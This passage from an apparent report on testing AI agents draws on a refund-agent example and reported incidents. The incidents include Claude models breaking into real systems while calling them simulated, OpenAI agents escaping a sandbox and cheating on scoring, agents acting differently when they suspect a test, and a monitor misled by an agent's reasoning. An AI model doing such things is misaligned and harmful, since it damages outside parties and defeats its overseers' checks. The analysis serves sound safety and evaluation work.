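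The block on checking out with unread messages worked in a controlled experiment, though only in simulation. There is much less evidence for tracking an agent's gradual decline after release. Of the 262 papers in the review, 58 contributed a runtime monitor, but only two of those were mainly about validity over time. The review also cites a survey of 49 healthcare agents that found almost no provision for detecting such a decline.

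### When test results go out of date

A test result describes the agent and the shop on the day of the test. During a holiday promotion, the agent might save a note that customers have 60 days to return a purchase. In February, it could rely on that note instead of checking the current policy, which allows 30 days. The agent would still pass a stage test that starts with an empty memory, because it would have to look up the policy.

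The best-known illustrations of stale information are invented. Mirto and colleagues describe a medical agent that drafts advice from a kidney test taken 105 minutes earlier, although the hospital's limit is 60 minutes. Every component passes its own test, because the retrieval tool returns a valid record, the classifier meets its accuracy target and the message reads well. They state in their review that they constructed this case and two others, in industry and road safety, by combining documented problems with made-up faults and limits. The cases show how such a failure could happen, but not how often. The closest measurements come from Pakhomov and colleagues, whose agents completed fewer tasks when their history wrongly reported that a change had succeeded.

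Badagi and colleagues warn that a provider can update a hosted model without the customer changing anything, so an agent that passed its tests last month may fail them today. They recommend running the tests continuously instead of only before release. They argue this from engineering principles and give no figures for how often silent updates cause failures.

Each such update restarts the shop's count of clean requests, as its own changes do. If the model changes every month, the shop handles only about 830 live requests per version. Even if none of them produces a serious error, the 95% upper limit on the serious error rate is still about 0.36%. The shop could ask the provider for a fixed version or rerun its 3,000 simulated requests after every change.

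Each test result should therefore come with conditions that end its validity. Mirto and colleagues identify three main sources of change: the agent's memory and retrieved information, its tools, and its surroundings. For each, they want developers to decide in advance which changes cancel earlier evidence and which tests must follow. The shop's list might look like this:

| Change | Evidence that expires | Tests to repeat |
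|---|---|---|
| The provider updates the model | All of it | Recorded cases, simulation and sandbox |
| The return period changes from 30 to 45 days | Results for refund decisions | Recorded cases with corrected answers, and cases near the new limit |
| The payment tool gains a new kind of voucher | Results for payments | Sandbox payments, including timeouts and repeated requests |
| The agent has added three months of notes | Results from tests with an empty memory | The same tests with a copy of the current notes |
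| Holiday orders change the mix of requests | The estimate of overall success | A fresh sample of live cases |

A calendar date is a useful backstop for changes nobody noticed, but it can't replace the list, because age alone doesn't show whether a test result is still valid. Yesterday's test is unreliable if the model changed overnight, while a year-old test of an unchanged payment tool may still hold.

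Medical device regulation offers a precedent. The US Food and Drug Administration has issued guidance on plans that set out in advance how a device's AI may change, and European law requires manufacturers to keep monitoring devices after sale. These rules show that regulators consider such evidence worth maintaining, but not that expiry conditions prevent failures in agents. Mirto and colleagues suggest expiry conditions as a direction for research and don't test them. A shop could try them with little effort, since a program can rerun most of the tests overnight.

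## When behaviour in simulation does not match behaviour in deployment

An up-to-date test result can still mislead, because an agent may behave differently when it thinks it is in a test. Suppose the refund agent suspects a test because every customer in the sandbox has an email address ending in "example.com". It may check each customer's identity carefully there, then take shortcuts with live customers.

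An agent can also mistake reality for a test. If a real customer has the surname Test and an order for one cent, the agent may decide that she is part of a simulation and pay whatever she asks because it thinks no money will move. In 2026, AI agents broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, and some had reasoned that their surroundings were simulated.

An agent that suspects it is being tested can also behave worse than it would in live use. In the simulated vending business described earlier, a model considered refusing a refund because no real person would be harmed. A tester who knows only that the agent suspected a test therefore can't tell whether its score is too high or too low.

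### Measuring evaluation awareness

The simplest measure of evaluation awareness is how often a model mentions a possible test in the reasoning it writes before it acts. But a model can mention a test and still act as it would otherwise, so this measure alone does not show that its behaviour changed.

Let $a$ be the share of test runs in which an agent suspects a test. Let $v_s$ be its rate of serious errors when it suspects one, and $v_u$ its rate when it doesn't. The test then measures

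$$v_{\text{test}} = a\,v_s + (1-a)\,v_u$$

If the agent makes serious errors equally often whether or not it suspects a test, its suspicion does not bias the estimated error rate. But suppose the refund agent suspects a test in 95% of simulated cases, makes no serious errors in those, and makes them in 5% of the rest. The test will show an error rate of 0.25%, while the rate for live customers who don't make the agent suspicious will be 5%.

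A clean record is also weaker evidence in this situation, because only about 15 of 300 clean runs would involve an unsuspecting agent. For 15 runs, the calculation behind the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of 18% on the unsuspecting agent's error rate, instead of the 1% it gives for 300.

Written reasoning is also incomplete, since models don't always write down everything that affects their actions. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines recorded runs in which Claude models reached real systems by accident, and uses several other measures to assess whether the models recognised that the systems were real. The same methods can show whether a model recognises a test.

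Researchers can pause a run and ask the model about its situation, but the answers depend on how they ask. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real-world harm 13% of the time when asked normally, and 27% when the researchers described its answer as a private note that the operators would not read.

Another method is to show the evidence to a separate copy of the model without the preceding history. Copies of Mythos 5 judged that 79% of the tool results from its run probably came from real systems, so the model could recognise the evidence. During the run, however, its reasoning clearly identified only about 1% of these results as real.

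The researchers also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 described its surroundings as simulated in its reasoning, the tools' output described those surroundings as real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the tools can produce made-up explanations.

### Whether a belief changes behaviour

To find out whether these beliefs affected the models' actions, the researchers edited the recorded runs and let the models continue from there. They added signs that a system was real, or stated outright that it was real or off limits:

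| Model and behaviour measured | No change | More signs that the system is real | Explicit statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 acts against outside systems | About 45% | About 45% | 0% by the original route |
| Claude Opus 4.7 acts on a real company's system | 69% | 67% | 0% |
| An internal research model stops its attack within ten actions | 5.5% | – | 100% |

The explicit statements differed across the three models. Mythos 5 read that the system was live on the public internet, and Opus 4.7 read that access was prohibited. The researchers inserted a statement into the internal model's own reasoning saying that the situation was real.

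Extra signs of reality raised the share of Mythos 5's runs with output mentioning that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead about as often. A tester who measured only the model's statements would have expected its behaviour to improve greatly. Even after the explicit statement, 22% of its runs included a search for a simulated way to carry out the same plan.

Opus 4.7 already accepted that the company was real, so more evidence of this made no difference. It had assumed that the organisers had permission to include the company. When the company's system displayed a notice that access was not permitted, the share of runs in which Opus 4.7 acted on the system fell to 23%.

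These experiments don't perfectly reproduce the original conditions. In the longer continuations, a Claude model made up the tool replies, and language models did most of the grading. Each continuation also began partway through a run, so the model may have carried on partly because its history already contained harmful actions. The comparisons between conditions are more reliable than the percentages.

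The shop could run a similar experiment without special access to the model. It could give the agent 200 refund requests with obvious signs of a test, such as invented-looking names and round prices, then repeat the same requests with more natural details. A difference in serious errors would show that the signs affected the agent's conduct, but it would not be enough for the agent to mention testing more often while its errors stayed the same.

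### Are stage tests easier to recognise?

An agent might recognise a test of one stage more easily than a test of a whole task, because the stage test starts in the middle of a conversation that the agent didn't have. The history that testers write for that conversation may also be too tidy to look real. But a short test gives the simulator less time to make a mistake that reveals the test, such as letting the customer contradict herself.

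The runs Anthropic studied suggest that run length matters, though they don't compare stage tests with whole tasks. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to its harmful plan, it acknowledged a possible real-world impact in up to 88% of its answers to follow-up questions. The rate fell to about 15% some 200 actions later, and eventually to nearly zero. It rose to about 40% after the harness replaced much of the history with a summary for the second time. A model in a stage test that starts from a summary may therefore hold different beliefs from one that reached the same point in a full run.

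A reminder of the rules also had less effect as the run continued. The researchers told Mythos 5 that it could act only on the systems named in its task. It stopped immediately in 90% of continuations when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when three of its own turns followed the reminder. If the refund agent's prepared state restates the $100 limit just before the payment stage, the agent may obey the limit more often in the stage test than it will after a long conversation.

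The shop can measure both effects. It can give a separate copy of the agent a mixture of stage tests, end-to-end tests and past live cases, and ask it which are real. Then it can compare how the agent behaves at the same payment decision when a test starts it there and when it gets there through its own earlier steps. Saved live cases are a good starting point for these tests, because Andon Labs found that models were less suspicious when a simulation began as a copy of a real business.

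### The simulation game

Testing can restrain even an agent that would otherwise misbehave, provided it can't tell a test from deployment. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) models this as a game in which the agent chooses between a good action and a bad one, and the tester may simulate the agent several times before releasing it. A bad action in any simulation ends the game with a payoff of zero. In the paper's simplest example, the agent's payoff after release is 10 for the bad action and 1 for the good one.

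The agent can't distinguish simulation from reality or remember whether it has already been in a simulation. It therefore has to choose one probability $x$ of acting well and use it everywhere. In the paper, chance decides whether the tester runs another simulation. If the tester instead always runs $n$ of them, the calculation is easier, and the agent's expected payoff is

$$U(x) = x^n\,[\,x \cdot 1 + (1-x) \cdot 10\,] = x^n(10 - 9x)$$

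The factor $x^n$ is its chance of passing every simulation, and the bracket is its average payoff after release. Setting the derivative to zero gives the agent's best choice:

$$x^* = \min\left\{1,\ \frac{10n}{9(n+1)}\right\}$$

| Simulations | Best probability of acting well | Chance that the agent is released and then misbehaves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 25% |
| 2 | 74% | 14% |
| 4 | 89% | 7% |
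| 9 | 100% | 0% |

Here, testing screens out some agents that misbehave and gives the others a reason to behave well. With nine simulations, a badly disposed agent does best by always acting well, because any attempt to get the payoff of 10 is too likely to prevent its release.

If the agent can recognise a simulation, it behaves well in every one, is released and then takes the 10. Running more simulations does not prevent this. Tewolde and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen, which sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests.

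An agent that can't always tell a simulation from a live case can still exploit the differences between them. Suppose 10% of live cases contain a detail that never appears in simulation, such as a bank reference in the right format. The agent can misbehave in those cases with no risk that it is being tested, and behave perfectly in all nine simulations and the other 90% of live cases. The shop should therefore look for details that occur only in live cases before it relies on a clean record.

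Memory can also let an agent distinguish tests from deployment. An agent that keeps notes between cases could record that it has passed nine tests and conclude that the next customer is real. Restoring the same memory before each test prevents this, as long as the live agent doesn't receive information that reveals it has been released.

The game also allows several scenarios and several rounds after release. An agent may then behave well in one scenario to get the chance to misbehave in another. If the shop tests only card refunds, for example, a misaligned agent has an incentive to handle those correctly and cheat on vouchers.

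All this assumes that the agent calculates its interests and acts on them. The paper's experiments compare algorithms for solving such games, so they don't show how language models respond to testing. If an agent misreads the refund policy, tests can still detect the error, but they won't make the agent more careful, because it isn't following a strategy that testing could discourage.

### Tests that reached real systems

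Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. The September assessment added a fourth incident, which the company found after its first search had missed some records. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

All four incidents happened in exercises built by the same outside partner. Each exercise gave a model a fictional scenario and asked it to retrieve a secret from a target computer. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. The instructions also didn't specify which systems it was allowed to attack.

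| Model | How it understood the situation | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | It repeatedly called the internet a simulation | It published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and entered a security company's database |
| Internal research model | It investigated and decided that the internet was a replica | It broke into an unrelated system, then recognised a real company and stopped |
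| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | It knew that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise | It downloaded and altered user records |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It treated outside computers as part of the exercise | It entered another party's system and read one person's information |

Only the first two models mistook the real internet for a simulation. Opus 4.7's mistake was about what it was permitted to do, so a more realistic environment would not have corrected it.

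In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, largely because the models had said they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that it should not have relied so heavily on those statements. It now attributes the behaviour to recklessness in pursuit of the task and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. When Mythos 5 acknowledged some chance of real harm and researchers asked why it was continuing, it went back to insisting that everything was simulated in 56% of cases, and stopped or reduced its actions in only 7%.

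Training may have encouraged this. Many training environments are simulations, so a model that is unsure whether it is in one may tend to assume it is. Anthropic didn't find a single cause, but it found that Mythos 5's training had left out some tasks that reward a model for accepting a legitimate obstacle, which the company now considers a mistake. A version trained with more of these tasks showed less biased reasoning.

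Anthropic then recreated the situation in simulation. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so these rates aren't estimates for ordinary use. They are also hard to interpret because in every harmful run the model's output had correctly identified at least part of the situation as fake. The test can't measure how often the newer models would do something severely harmful after wrongly identifying a real situation as fake.

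OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, for a different reason. METR, an independent evaluator, found strong evidence in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents often knew the break-in was outside their task, and found no agents that had concluded it was an intended part of the task.

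OpenAI had meant to keep the agents separate from each other and off the internet. But the agents shared a service for installing software, and that service had a limited internet connection. About 1,200 agents used the service as an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Most seem to have been looking for information about how the test was scored.

Many of the agents' tasks were impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. Most agents had already obtained the correct answers by cheating, but they believed that the scorer would also check how they had found them. OpenAI's version did not. The agents misunderstood how the test was scored, even though they knew that Hugging Face was real.

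METR relied heavily on AI agents to read about 1,300 very long transcripts, and warns that the agents made mistakes. It also didn't examine OpenAI's planned repairs, so the evidence for those comes from OpenAI.

There had been warnings in late May, when an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and some forbidden internet access. After an outage in early July, the company rebuilt the shared service, which erased the messages. It restarted its tests without understanding why the messages mattered, and the agents soon set up another board. If the refund agent's sandbox ever sends a real email, the shop should stop testing until it knows how that happened and what else the agent can reach.

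### Realism, replays and isolation

More realistic tests make it harder for an agent to behave well only when tested, but they also make live cases harder to tell apart from tests. An agent that thinks anything is acceptable in a simulation may still be reckless in a realistic one, and could mistake live cases for simulations more often. The shop should therefore fail a refund agent that pays an unverified customer, even if the agent correctly reasoned that no money would move. It should also avoid telling the agent that test payments are harmless, because real money could move if the test were connected to the live payment system by mistake.

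Realistic simulations are hard to build. Anthropic says the human messages in its simulations may reveal that the scenarios are simulated, because a language model writes them. The inaccuracies of simulated customers described earlier can be clues that an interaction is simulated, as well as sources of error.

A business that wants to predict live behaviour should also test the version of the agent it will release, including its software and instructions. OpenAI found that models' tendency to compromise computer systems in this type of test could fall more than a hundredfold when they used the standard ChatGPT harness and instructions. Tests without those protections are useful for finding out what a model might do if the protections failed.

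Replays of real work include details that a tester might not think to invent, and they can be repeated. When the internal research model stopped attacking the real company, this was probably luck rather than the good judgement it seemed to be, because the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in each stretch of ten actions, it would still be attacking after 120 actions in about half of the runs.

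A replay shows how an agent continues from another agent's history, but the agent may act differently when the history is its own. Results also vary by case. Claude Opus 5 declined to continue every time at the key decision in the Mythos 5 run, but it almost always went ahead at the corresponding point in the internal model's run. The shop therefore needs both many saved cases and complete runs by the new agent.

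Replays need isolation as much as invented cases do. A copied refund case may contain a working email address or payment key, which the shop must replace before the agent sees the case. The shop should then try to send an email, make a payment and reach an outside website from inside the sandbox, confirm that all three attempts fail, and repeat these checks after every change to the setup.

Such checks would probably have exposed the configuration error in Anthropic's exercises. They are less reliable against unknown flaws. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, and agents later found a way out. The checks also offer no protection when a tester deliberately connects a model to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a case in which the UK government's AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test and the model took unauthorised actions.

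Both companies have added monitoring that can stop a test in progress. Anthropic now halts runs when a model probes its sandbox or unexpectedly reaches the internet, and sets requirements for outside partners. OpenAI has introduced stricter isolation and monitors the reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or evaluation. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

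The reasoning that misleads an agent can also mislead its monitor. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. Without that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of them. The shop's monitor should therefore check payments and outgoing connections directly, whatever explanation the agent gives.

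Finally, an agent needs a way to stop when its task is impossible. The early Opus 4.6 model tried to abandon its exercise after accidentally making the target unreachable, but the command didn't work, and it tried seven more times. When researchers gave the internal research model a clear option to end a broken task without penalty, it did so in every replay within four turns of losing its target. The refund agent should be able to pass a case to staff in every testing phase, and the shop should include some requests the agent can't complete, to check that it passes them on.
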